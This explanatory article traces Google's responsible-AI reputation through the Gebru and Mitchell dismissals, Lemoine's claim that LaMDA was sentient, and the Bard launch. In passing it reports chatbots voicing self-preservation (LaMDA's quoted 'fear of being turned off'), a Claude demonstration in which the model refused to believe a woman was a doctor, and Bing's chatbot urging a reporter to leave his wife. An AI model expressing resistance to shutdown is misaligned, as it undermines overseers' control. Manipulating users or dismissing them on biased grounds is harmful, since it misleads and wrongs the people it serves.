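# Google's reputation on responsible AI after the Gebru and Mitchell dismissals

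## The dismissals and the first damage to Google's standing

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell are computer scientists who together led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of artificial intelligence. Google parted with Gebru in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words. It fired Mitchell in February 2021. Google has since put these systems at the centre of its products, and critics, journalists and some of its own staff still cite the dismissals when interpreting how it uses the models. Whether that is fair depends partly on what happened that winter, which the people involved describe differently.

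### The team and the paper

Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft in 2016. A year later, two colleagues who wanted the company's AI products to be more ethical asked her to manage them, and the team grew from there, according to Bloomberg's April 2021 investigation, *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She was already known for a study, written with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, showing that software for guessing gender from photographs was nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women.

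By the end of 2020 the team had about a dozen members, some of them social scientists. It mainly did research, but it also changed products. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, written for Wired, describes how a team member spoke quietly to a Gmail engineer about suggested replies that assumed an engineer was "he". Gmail's developers later dropped gendered pronouns from the feature. The team also helped persuade Google to offer face recognition only to vetted media customers, and only for identifying public figures, while Amazon and Microsoft sold theirs for almost any use. Google gave up potential revenue by doing this, so the team had some influence. It also met resistance. When Gebru wanted to test whether pedestrian detection at Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, worked equally well for all skin tones, she had to go through months of meetings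 before she could start.

The paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" began with a message that Gebru sent in September 2020 to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had encouraged Gebru to help colleagues develop language models in line with the company's AI principles, its public rules for the use of AI. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors surveyed existing research and ran no new experiments. The original version had 128 citations.

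Much of their argument starts from scale. Engineers improve a language model by training it on more text, and the web is the easiest place to find enough of it. BERT, a Google model already used in the company's search engine, learned from 3.3 billion words, and GPT-3, built by the rival laboratory OpenAI, learned from almost half a trillion. Nobody can clean a collection that large or know exactly what is in it. Some of the text comes from forums such as Reddit, where derogatory language can be common, and a model trained on such text picks up its prejudices. Training also uses a lot of energy, because it runs on tens or even thousands of powerful processors.

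"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warned that people would mistake fluent text for understanding. It argued that a language model uses statistics to repeat words without knowing what they imply, much as a parrot does. A model might pass a test of understanding by manipulating only the form of language. In that case, according to a passage VentureBeat quoted from the paper, researchers may have "been led down the garden path".

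Few specialists found the paper shocking. Simonite reported that one academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road". The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg criticised a finished version as politically one-sided and too preoccupied with size, but endorsed most of its content.

### How Gebru left

In November 2020, after the paper had passed Google's internal review and been submitted to a conference, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. Gebru replied with six pages of argument. On 1 December she offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once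 she had time to steady her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the laboratory that housed the team, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

The next day, Kacholia rejected Gebru's conditions and ended her employment immediately, partly because of Gebru's email to the mailing list, which Kacholia considered inappropriate for a manager. Google says it accepted Gebru's resignation, but Gebru says it fired her and mocks the official version as "resignating" her.

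Google's action was closer to a dismissal than to the acceptance of a resignation, even if Gebru's ultimatum gave the company the opportunity. She had written that she might leave, but she attached conditions and a handover period. Google chose the date and cited a complaint about her conduct as the reason for acting quickly.

Dean defended the decision in an email that Google made public. He wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research, including newer work on reducing bias and on making models more energy-efficient. He added that the authors had not allowed the usual time for approval. He may well have been right about the missing citations, but authors normally fix such gaps by revising, so the gaps do not explain the order to retract. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google had not enforced the deadline consistently, and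 Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google Brain in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Reviewers for the conference later accepted the paper.

Other explanations concern Gebru's position in the company. For two years, she and Mitchell had brought Dean complaints of harassment and discrimination. One Google researcher, citing a heated dispute on a mailing list, told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm". Google said that managers had held back their feedback for fear that she would spread it internally. Some employees suspected a turf battle with ethics groups closer to the product teams. Gebru told MIT Technology Review, "I don't think the end result was just about this paper." Her case is therefore weaker evidence of simple censorship than many later retellings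 imply, and it is also evidence of how Google treated an employee who complained.

### How Mitchell left

Mitchell blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's exit. In January 2021 she used a script to search her corporate email for examples of discrimination against Gebru, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Google's security software flagged a large removal of data and locked her account. The company fired her five weeks later, on 19 February. A spokesman said a review had confirmed several breaches of Google's conduct and security rules, including the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

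Mitchell's lawyers answered that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. When the company first locked her out, her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, had said it was concerned about retaliation.

Both sides could be partly right. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending her emails with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses. Copying internal emails to a private account can break an ordinary security rule, whatever the motive. But Google did not identify the business-sensitive documents in its statement, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was or whether the company would have fired an employee who had criticized it less.

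### Signatures, refusals and lost staff

The quickest protest was a petition. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed by the morning of 4 December. On 15 December MIT Technology Review counted over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others. Few people signed after that. In late March, after Mitchell's firing, the totals were nearly 2,700 employees and over 4,300 others. Gizmodo quoted the signatories' objection to "unprecedented research censorship". The employees' signatures are more telling because they were accusing their own employer.

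Far fewer people refused Google's money in protest. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, had applied for a Google award because he thought the company was building a strong ethics team. In March 2021 Google offered him $60,000 and he turned it down. The company told CNN Business, in a story that Soga TV reposted as *Google wants to give researchers money*, that it had made more than 6,500 academic grants over 15 years and that Stark was the first person to decline one. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who works on data storage rather than AI ethics, had received $30,000 from Google in 2018 and said he would accept no more. Two robotics professors also withdrew from a Google workshop.

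The executive committee of FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021. Google had sponsored every meeting since the first in 2018. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, told Times Higher Education that Google would be "on equal footing" with other applicants the following year. Queer in AI, Black in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that support under-represented researchers, jointly announced an end to Google sponsorship, according to a petition by the AnitaB and GHC community. The petitioners urged a larger women-in-technology organisation to do the same.

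Several of these bodies were close to the two women. Gebru had co-founded both Black in AI and FAccT, and Mitchell was a programme co-chair of the conference, although Ekstrand said that Gebru took no part in the sponsorship decision. Further out, support was thin. The AnitaB petition gathered 469 supporters, and a call by the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants to boycott Google's recruiters showed 719. Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell, one of the roboticists who withdrew, called the boycott "a drop in the ocean" next to the number of academics working with Google. She was speaking to James Vincent of The Verge, whose April 2021 article Low (2021) reposted as *Google Has Ruined Its Reputation With AI Researchers. Is the Damage Irreparable?*

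Some of the refusals did not last, but FAccT's continued for at least one more year. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, record a 2022 vote that rejected Google and Meta as sponsors. Yet the 2022 conference accepted $75,000 of its $365,000 in sponsorship from DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google. DeepMind had also remained a sponsor in 2021. Barocas and Hildebrandt note that a committee that votes company by company may reject whichever firm has had a recent scandal and admit others much like it. The conference also needed the money, since sponsorship covered nearly half of its expenses.

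FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now states that accepting support does not mean endorsing a sponsor's values or actions. In June 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery, which runs the conference, thanked Google DeepMind and Meta among that year's sponsors in *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). By then, Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Gebru's former laboratory.

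The big machine learning conferences were always less likely to give up Google's sponsorship. The president of ICML told CNN Business in 2021 that the conference was open to Google's sponsorship that year, and Google was again a top-tier "Diamond" sponsor in 2026, according to Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026). Google also helped fund the Women in Machine Learning workshop at NeurIPS, another of these conferences, in 2025, according to Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025). Women in Machine Learning had revised its sponsorship policy after the dismissals.

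Google lost more in people and trust than in sponsorships. David Baker, a director who had worked there for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's treatment. Bengio left in April 2021 and joined Apple. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability and a friend of Gebru's, told Vincent that the affair had convinced her not to pursue a career in industry. In an internal poll that Bloomberg saw, approval of Dean on diversity and inclusion fell 27 percentage points among his staff in a year, to 62%.

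Some academics reacted more calmly. Several told Vincent that they would still work with Google and that people who take jobs in corporate laboratories have to accept interference. One professor saw no coherent principle for accepting money from the US Department of Defense but refusing it from Google.

### Google's attempt at repair

On 18 February 2021, the day before it fired Mitchell, Google announced that Marian Croak, a senior Black engineering executive, would lead its responsible AI work. The reorganisation covered about 100 engineers in ten teams, according to VentureBeat. It included the Ethical AI team, some of whose members felt blindsided. The next day Dean emailed staff to say he was sorry that the company had not handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity". He told a staff meeting, "I take some amount of responsibility", but The National (2021) noted that he did not apologise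 directly to Gebru.

Google promised to judge executives partly on diversity and to double the human resources staff who work on retaining employees. It also said that hundreds of people already worked on responsible AI and that it would expand those teams. The Ethical AI team still had no leaders in April 2021, when one member, Alex Hanna, told Bloomberg, "It still feels like we're in a holding pattern." The promise to expand the responsible AI teams came up again when Google launched its chatbot Bard in 2023.

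As part of the changes to research review, Dean promised clearer guidance, which answered the complaint that Gebru had faced anonymous objections. But a Google source told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from lawyers and product teams, whom critics suspected of softening results. The critics had grounds for suspicion beyond the stochastic parrots paper. Reuters had reported in December 2020 that a manager told one author to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in a later paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology.

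Dean thought Google could regain trust by publishing excellent research, including on responsible AI. That would not have satisfied Kress-Gazit, who already believed what Google published but doubted that it published everything: "It'll be the truth but not the whole truth."

### LaMDA at Google I/O

In May 2021 critics cited the dismissals when criticizing a Google product for the first time. At I/O, its annual developer conference, Google presented LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google engineer Blake Lemoine described as sentient a year later. Chief executive Sundar Pichai promised that the company would design its AI models with fairness, accuracy, safety and privacy in mind. Gebru called this "ethics washing", The Verge reported in *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O*.

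In its blog post on LaMDA, Google acknowledged that language models can absorb bias, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, all risks that the stochastic parrots paper had covered. Bender wanted to know what the company was doing about them. Google mentioned vetting the training text but gave no details, and she pointed out that it had removed two experts on these problems. Dean told the news site CNET that Google had taken a "reputational hit" and needed to move past the episode. He said the company did not shy away from criticism of its products, provided that critics kept to the facts and gave due weight to the wider work in the field.

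Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University who had left Google in 2019 after clashing with management, wrote that teams spend months preparing I/O announcements, so "this plan was in place when Google fired Timnit". Her premise is plausible, and LaMDA's prominence at the event shows how important the technology Gebru had criticised was to Google. The timing is weaker evidence of motive. Google had announced BERT's role in its search engine in October 2019, a year before the dispute, so managers had commercial reasons to dislike the paper whether or not they were planning to launch LaMDA. Simonite, writing three weeks after I/O, could not establish who had decided to quash the paper.

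## The LaMDA sentience claim of 2022

In June 2022, before Google had released LaMDA to the public, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the Washington Post that the system was sentient, or able to feel. Within days, the dismissals came up again in support of two arguments. Lemoine saw himself as the latest ethics worker whom Google had punished for speaking up. Gebru and Mitchell thought he was wrong about LaMDA and said they had warned Google that people would make this mistake.

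### Lemoine's tests and Google's answer

Lemoine had spent most of his seven years at Google on search and personalization, and had helped develop an algorithm for removing bias from machine learning systems. During the pandemic he moved to the company's Responsible AI organization because he wanted work with a clearer public benefit. In autumn 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language, according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), the story that made the case public.

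When Lemoine typed questions about religion, LaMDA's replies turned to its rights and personhood, and he pressed further. He also complained to it that Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which requires robots to protect themselves unless this conflicts with human orders or safety, seemed to describe slaves. LaMDA responded with a question about how a slave differs from a butler. Lemoine answered that a butler gets paid. LaMDA's reply was that it needed no money because it was an AI, which he took as a sign of self-awareness.

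In April 2022 Lemoine sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", in which LaMDA's replies describe "a very deep fear of being turned off". In the published version, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a colleague combined several sessions into one conversation and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's responses. His internal report was more cautious than his later interviews. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* noted that the report said nobody could yet settle whether LaMDA was sentient. He told Tiku, "I know a person when I talk to it," and said that he had reached this conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to devise experiments to prove it.

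Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation group, looked into the claim and rejected it. Gennai's group reviewed products against the company's AI principles. A spokesman said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "and lots of evidence against it".

Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for violating its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a 200-person mailing list under the subject "LaMDA is sentient" and asked his colleagues to take care of it. Nobody replied. The Post ran Tiku's story on 11 June, and in July Google fired Lemoine for breaking its confidentiality rules. *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) reported that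 he later said LaMDA was also racist and biased. This claim was much closer to what Google had asked him to look for, but it drew far less attention.

### Did Google punish him for speaking up?

According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Lemoine wrote in a blog post that his treatment followed a pattern of unfairness towards Google's ethics staff. He was referring to the dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell.

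| | Message | Audience | Google's stated ground | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Large language models carry risks; Google silences marginalized staff | An academic conference; an internal mailing list | Conduct unfit for a manager | Reviewers accepted the paper |
| Mitchell | Racism and sexism lay behind Gebru's exit | Colleagues and the public | Removal of confidential documents | No technical claim in dispute |
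| Lemoine | LaMDA is a person | Executives, a lawyer, a congressional committee, a newspaper | Breach of confidentiality | Near-unanimous rejection |

In all three cases, Google cited the employee's conduct, not the criticism itself. This is consistent with both Lemoine's theory and the ordinary enforcement of company rules, so the stated grounds alone are not enough to tell whether Lemoine is right.

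Lemoine had weaker grounds for complaint than Gebru. Google examined his claim and told him why it disagreed, whereas Gebru faced anonymous objections to a paper that had already passed internal review. Lemoine also gave outsiders transcripts of internal conversations with an unreleased product, which most employers would forbid.

Experts also saw the two claims very differently. *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, found that Gebru's paper "should not really have ruffled any feathers". Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. An employee can be wrong and still deserve protection. But Gebru's exit was so serious because it raised the suspicion that Google was burying a damaging truth, and it is hard to argue that Google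 fired Lemoine for that reason.

Google's spokesman also told Tiku that Lemoine was a software engineer, not an ethicist. This was a weak defence, because Lemoine worked in Responsible AI and Mitchell used to send new employees interested in ethics to meet him, telling them he was "Google's conscience".

### What Gebru and Mitchell had warned about

Six days after Tiku's story, the Post published *We Warned Google*, in which Gebru and Mitchell (2022) called Lemoine's belief "exactly what we had warned would happen". Their earlier paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), did warn that the human tendency to "impute meaning where there is none" can mislead "both NLP researchers and the general public". NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds these systems, so the warning covered people like Lemoine. He worked in the part of Google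 responsible for catching such problems, and he believed LaMDA was sentient even though he knew it was, in his words, "this computer program we built recently".

The paper was about meaning, not feelings, so it only partly fits Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) recounts one of its examples, in which police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The people who trusted that translation misunderstood a real message, and Lemoine made a bigger mistake of the same kind by believing that LaMDA's text came from someone.

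Tiku's session with LaMDA supports this reading. She asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that LaMDA had assumed she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. Once she phrased her messages as he advised, the conversation flowed. If LaMDA's account of itself changed with the user's expectations, Lemoine's transcripts are poor evidence of an inner life.

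Still, Lemoine was only one engineer, and the 200 colleagues who ignored his email were presumably not convinced. Google had itself warned, in a January 2022 paper on LaMDA, that people might confide in humanlike chat programs even when they know that no human is there. The behaviour of Google's leaders was better evidence for Gebru and Mitchell's warning. Agüera y Arcas, who dismissed Lemoine's claim, had just written of LaMDA in the Economist, "I increasingly felt like I was talking to something intelligent." Later events have also supported the warning. Fortune has since added to Prater's article that many other people now believe chatbots are conscious, and that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has warned about this.

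Gebru and Mitchell's article is less reliable on their own departures from Google. They wrote that Google was not pleased with the paper and that "we were subsequently very publicly fired", but they left out Gebru's ultimatum and the documents that Mitchell copied.

### Sentience and blame

Gebru and Mitchell also wrote that talk of sentience implies that any wrongdoing is "the work of an independent being" and not of the company that built the product. Lemoine's account of the lawyer is a small example, because it attributes to the software a step that contributed to his losing his job. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), he denied hiring the lawyer and said that he had only made an introduction, after which LaMDA retained the lawyer itself.

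Gebru returned to the point in October 2026, after weeks of warnings from AI executives that their own products might prove destructive. In an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), she argued that companies should not be able to escape responsibility by saying that a model got out of control (*专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, 2026).

Others think machine consciousness is a fair question regardless of who profits from it. In his internal report, Lemoine asked only that Google take it seriously. Agüera y Arcas argued in the Economist that neural networks were moving towards consciousness, and the philosopher Miriam Gorr examined the case in *AI and Human Interaction* to ask what we can learn from such claims. They are right that a belief may be convenient for a company and still be true. Sentience also wouldn't excuse anyone from responsibility, just as the law holds owners responsible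 for dog bites even though dogs can feel. Gebru and Mitchell's argument works better as a warning about excuses that companies might make. Google did not make this one in 2022, because it flatly denied that LaMDA was sentient.

### Have the warnings "all come true"?

By March 2023 Gebru's allies were saying that events had proved the paper right. Alex Hanna, who had left Google for DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, called the paper "pretty prescient" in an interview with Tech Brew (2023). DAIR's page for *Stochastic Parrots Day*, an event that month, listed "an engineer claiming that chatbots are sentient" among the harms that had occurred.

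In 2026, a user called thdr shared a bolder version on the programmers' forum Hacker News. *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true* attributed five warnings to the paper, about bias, energy, undocumented data, concentrated power and the lack of real understanding. Dozens of comments followed, many of them sceptical. One commenter pointed out that the paper is not organised as a list of predictions. Much of it is advice, such as weighing environmental impact first and documenting training data, so "come true" only loosely fits.

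Early models absorbed prejudice from the web. Gebru and Mitchell cited a test in which GPT-3 completed the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" with something violent 66 times out of 100. The evidence on recent models is more mixed, partly because developers now train them further to correct such behaviour. One commenter described a demonstration from about a year earlier in which Anthropic's model Claude refused to believe that a user was a doctor because she was a woman. Another replied that the setup might have led Claude to expect a male doctor, and asked whether anyone had tried swapping the sexes. Nobody reported doing so. Controlled tests of that sort are needed for the article's stronger claim that models amplify the bias they absorb.

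According to the article, training a single model emitted as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. The figure comes from a 2019 study that the paper cited, and MIT Technology Review explained that it applied to a special method in which computers search through many possible model designs. The same study estimated that training BERT emitted 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. The concern about energy use has held up better than the five-car figure. A commenter who doubted the points about bias and understanding called energy use "obviously a concern", and Gebru now raises it about data centres, which she says are not really necessary (Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*).

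The paper's warning about undocumented data has held up well. The article's example was the discovery of child sexual abuse material in the data behind an image model. That model worked with pictures rather than text, but the failure was the one the paper described, because the people who assembled the data did not know what was in it.

The article claimed that Google cared most about the warning that a few rich companies would gain control over language and culture. Nothing in Google's public explanation supports this claim. The warning is half right as a forecast. Training a leading model from scratch takes more money than most organisations have, but several Chinese developers let anyone download their models.

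**Understanding.** Most of the argument was about this warning. The paper relied on earlier work in which Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate about the world. They illustrated this with a story about an octopus, which Weil retold in New York magazine in 2023. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It succeeds until the other person meets a bear and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give any useful help.

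LaMDA matched that description fairly well. Lemoine told Tiku that LaMDA had "good ideas" about how to prove P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science. When she asked it for bold ideas on climate change, it suggested public transport and eating less meat.

The "stochastic parrot" description fits the models of 2026 badly. Collas (2026) acknowledges in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that they refute long-standing conjectures and solve problems that had been open for years, some for a few thousand dollars in computing. Readers can imagine meaning in a vague paragraph, but whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how they interpret it. The blogger segyges adds that Bender and Koller's argument concerned systems that learn from text alone, and so applies to no major model since 2023. Eryk Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the critique, wrote on his site Cybernetic Forests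 that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

The paper's defenders answer that the metaphor had a narrower purpose. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, says it names the mistake of concluding that a fluent model must be intelligent because people associate fluent language with intelligence. That is a fair account of what happened to Lemoine, but it does not answer people who point to the proofs, because their case does not rest on fluency. Collas argues instead that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems are only its residue. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, want critics to stop disputing whether the models work and ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost".

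These replies are a stronger defense of the paper's definition of meaning, which no list of solved problems can refute, than of its practical advice. Bender and colleagues urged researchers to look beyond ever larger language models, but the industry kept building larger ones, and their successors now do original mathematics.

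## The launch of Bard in 2023

On 21 March 2023 Google opened Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology, to some members of the public. A month later, Bloomberg reported in *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that Google had put speed ahead of its ethical commitments, citing internal documents and 18 current and former workers. More than a dozen of the workers called the dismissals a turning point.

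### From caution to "code red"

Google could have released a chatbot much earlier. The engineer Daniel De Freitas and his colleagues had built one called Meena, which Google described in a 2020 research paper. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said the team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the AI principles on safety and fairness. His account appeared in a Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Meena became LaMDA, and executives again declined to offer a public demonstration. De Freitas and his collaborator Noam Shazeer left in late 2021 to start their own chatbot company. Lemoine said that Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claims began causing controversy inside the company.

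OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December Google's management had declared a "code red", and Pichai had begun moving teams from other projects to AI products, according to Android Authority. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive flaws in new products if Google called the products "experiments".

The New York Times published an investigation in April 2023, which Communications Today reposted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Its reporters reviewed a recording in which Gennai told her staff about a meeting of senior research and safety executives. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told the executives that releasing AI was the company's priority. She recalled that he asked for their concerns and then added, "Let's get in line."

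Gennai also met that December with the responsible innovation group she led, which upheld Google's AI principles. Google scores products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. Child safety still required a score of 100%, but Gennai suggested that other categories could be more flexible: "On 'fairness,' we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something." Fairness was Google's term for reducing bias. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores, so it is hard to know how much extra bias this would have allowed. Gennai was giving a rough estimate, not announcing a rule, but she was preparing the group to accept lower scores.

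In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Shortly before the launch, Google asked staff to try the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone.

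### The overruled evaluation

In March, two members of Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. People familiar with the process told Bloomberg that the reviewers had found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and that Gennai overruled them. The Times's sources said that the reviewers had recommended blocking the launch, and that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

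Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". In her statement to Bloomberg, she said the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

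The two versions overlap more than they seem to, because Gennai could have both added risks to the list and deleted the recommendation. Her explanation to the Times implies that she thought the recommendation did not belong there. An undated Google outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, lets reviewers decide whether Google should pursue an application, but leaves the decision to a council of senior executives if it might affect several products. Google planned to put the same kind of AI into its search engine, so it made sense to send the Bard decision to senior executives. Removing the recommendation is harder to defend, because executives weighing a launch needed to know that the people who had examined the product opposed it.

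### Why staff blamed the dismissals

Bloomberg's sources said ethics work at Google became more frightening and less rewarding after Gebru and Mitchell left. "It was a scary time," said Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher who had joined DAIR, Gebru's institute. She said Google hired people like her to say when a product was not ready, which meant slowing their colleagues down. Another former employee asked to work on fairness in machine learning, but managers discouraged this so persistently that it affected the employee's performance review. The managers said it was getting in the way of "real work".

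Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for Google Cloud's deals and products and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Google had pledged in 2021 to double its ethics staff, but by 2023 workers described the group as "disempowered and demoralized". They said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to obstruct the new AI tools.

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a part-time Google researcher and university professor, had an experience closer to Gebru's. He had argued mathematically that the largest AI models carry unusual security and privacy risks. According to the Times, Google refused in January 2022 to let him publish a critical paper and asked for substantial changes, so he released it through his university, the École Polytechnique. Bloomberg described a milder dispute over a paper from late 2022, in which Google questioned his use of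 its name and he volunteered to drop it. In both accounts, he left Google in early 2023 partly because of how it handled such work. His case suggests that Google's promised reform of research review had not ended the kind of conflict that led to Gebru's dismissal.

Some of the named critics, including Mitchell, had a personal stake in the argument. Moorosi worked for Gebru's institute, and Whittaker, who told Bloomberg that "AI ethics has taken a back seat", had her own history of conflict with Google's management. The critics knew the company well, and the evidence about the launch came largely from documents and unnamed workers. But the claim that the dismissals were a turning point is a judgement about cause, and people who had sided with Gebru were more likely to make it. Bloomberg also simplified the history by attributing both departures to a dispute about fairness in AI research.

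### Competition and weak powers

The timing suggests that the dismissals did not clear the way for Bard. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 and held its chatbots back for nearly two more years. If she and Gebru had been the main obstacle, Google could have released LaMDA in 2021, when De Freitas and Shazeer were pressing for it. The controversies may have delayed a release. People familiar with Google told the Journal that years of disputes over its AI had made executives wary of public demonstrations, which might damage the company's reputation and its advertising business.

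Google's reviewers still had some power after the dismissals. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), the reviewers warned that the image generators Imagen and Parti could produce deepfakes, violent scenes and harmful stereotypes. Google stopped the models from depicting people, even in early internal tests. Staff complained that other companies' models could depict people, and researchers later allowed images of people without photorealistic faces. Google still did not release Imagen to the public that year.

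Competition explains the change at the end of 2022 much better than the dismissals do. Microsoft had not publicly fired the leaders of its ethics team, yet it released a similar product. Ten months before Google's reviewers tried to stop Bard, Microsoft ethicists and other employees had warned in documents that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. The company still put the chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be a fatal error at that moment to "worry about things that can be fixed later". In mid-March the company laid off what remained of its Ethics and Society team. Google and Microsoft took much the same risk within six weeks of each other, so the pressure they shared probably mattered more than Google's treatment of two researchers.

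The other rival explanation is that reviewers had too little power. Gebru and Mitchell's team was not responsible for reviewing products, so doubling the number of ethics researchers would not have given any of them a veto over Bard. Nextgov's *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’* (2018) described a formal review structure of three groups that Google had set up two years before Gebru left. Gennai had founded the responsible innovation group that year and had helped write the AI principles, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*.

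Bard did have a review, so the voluntary reviews that Bloomberg's sources complained about matter less here. Google's leaders had the authority to launch it whatever the reviewers thought. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google stated that it reviewed all generative AI projects, meaning those that produce text, images or other content, and that the number of reviews had more than doubled to over 500 that year. Even if that is true, the reviews may offer little protection if executives can set aside the results.

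Staff objected to Bard in front of thousands of colleagues, and two reviewers opposed it in writing. Google's leaders heard at least some of these concerns and went ahead, so fear of speaking up does not explain the launch very well either. The dismissals are better evidence of the state of the ethics staff in 2023, some of whom had come to think that speaking up was futile. If Gebru and Mitchell had still been there, the objections might have carried more weight, but the Ethical AI team would have faced the same commercial pressure and had no power to stop the product.

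### Was Bard safe enough?

Some Google staff thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals. Others wanted to release new technology as soon as possible because public feedback would improve it. Product teams often blamed the company's public commitment to ethics for its slowness. Nemade, who had left in 2020, told Bloomberg that he saw "some positive changes" from the code red.

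Google did take precautions. Fortune (2023) reported on launch day that the company had limited how much users could interact with Bard and put it on a separate site from its search engine. The responsible innovation group's work also led Google to restrict Bard's use of personal pronouns so that users would be less likely to treat it as human. This was a sensible change after Lemoine's experience with LaMDA, and it shows that the reviewers could still improve Bard even though they could not stop its launch.

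An Associated Press test that Fortune (2023) published six days after the launch supports the view that Bard was comparatively tame. Bard showed none of the disturbing behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot, which had compared one reporter to Hitler and urged another to leave his wife. But the employees who asked about flying and diving were worried about accuracy, and a long, friendly conversation could not show whether Bard still gave dangerously inaccurate advice. Bloomberg did not report how rival chatbots answered the same questions, so its examples do not prove that Bard was worse than they were.

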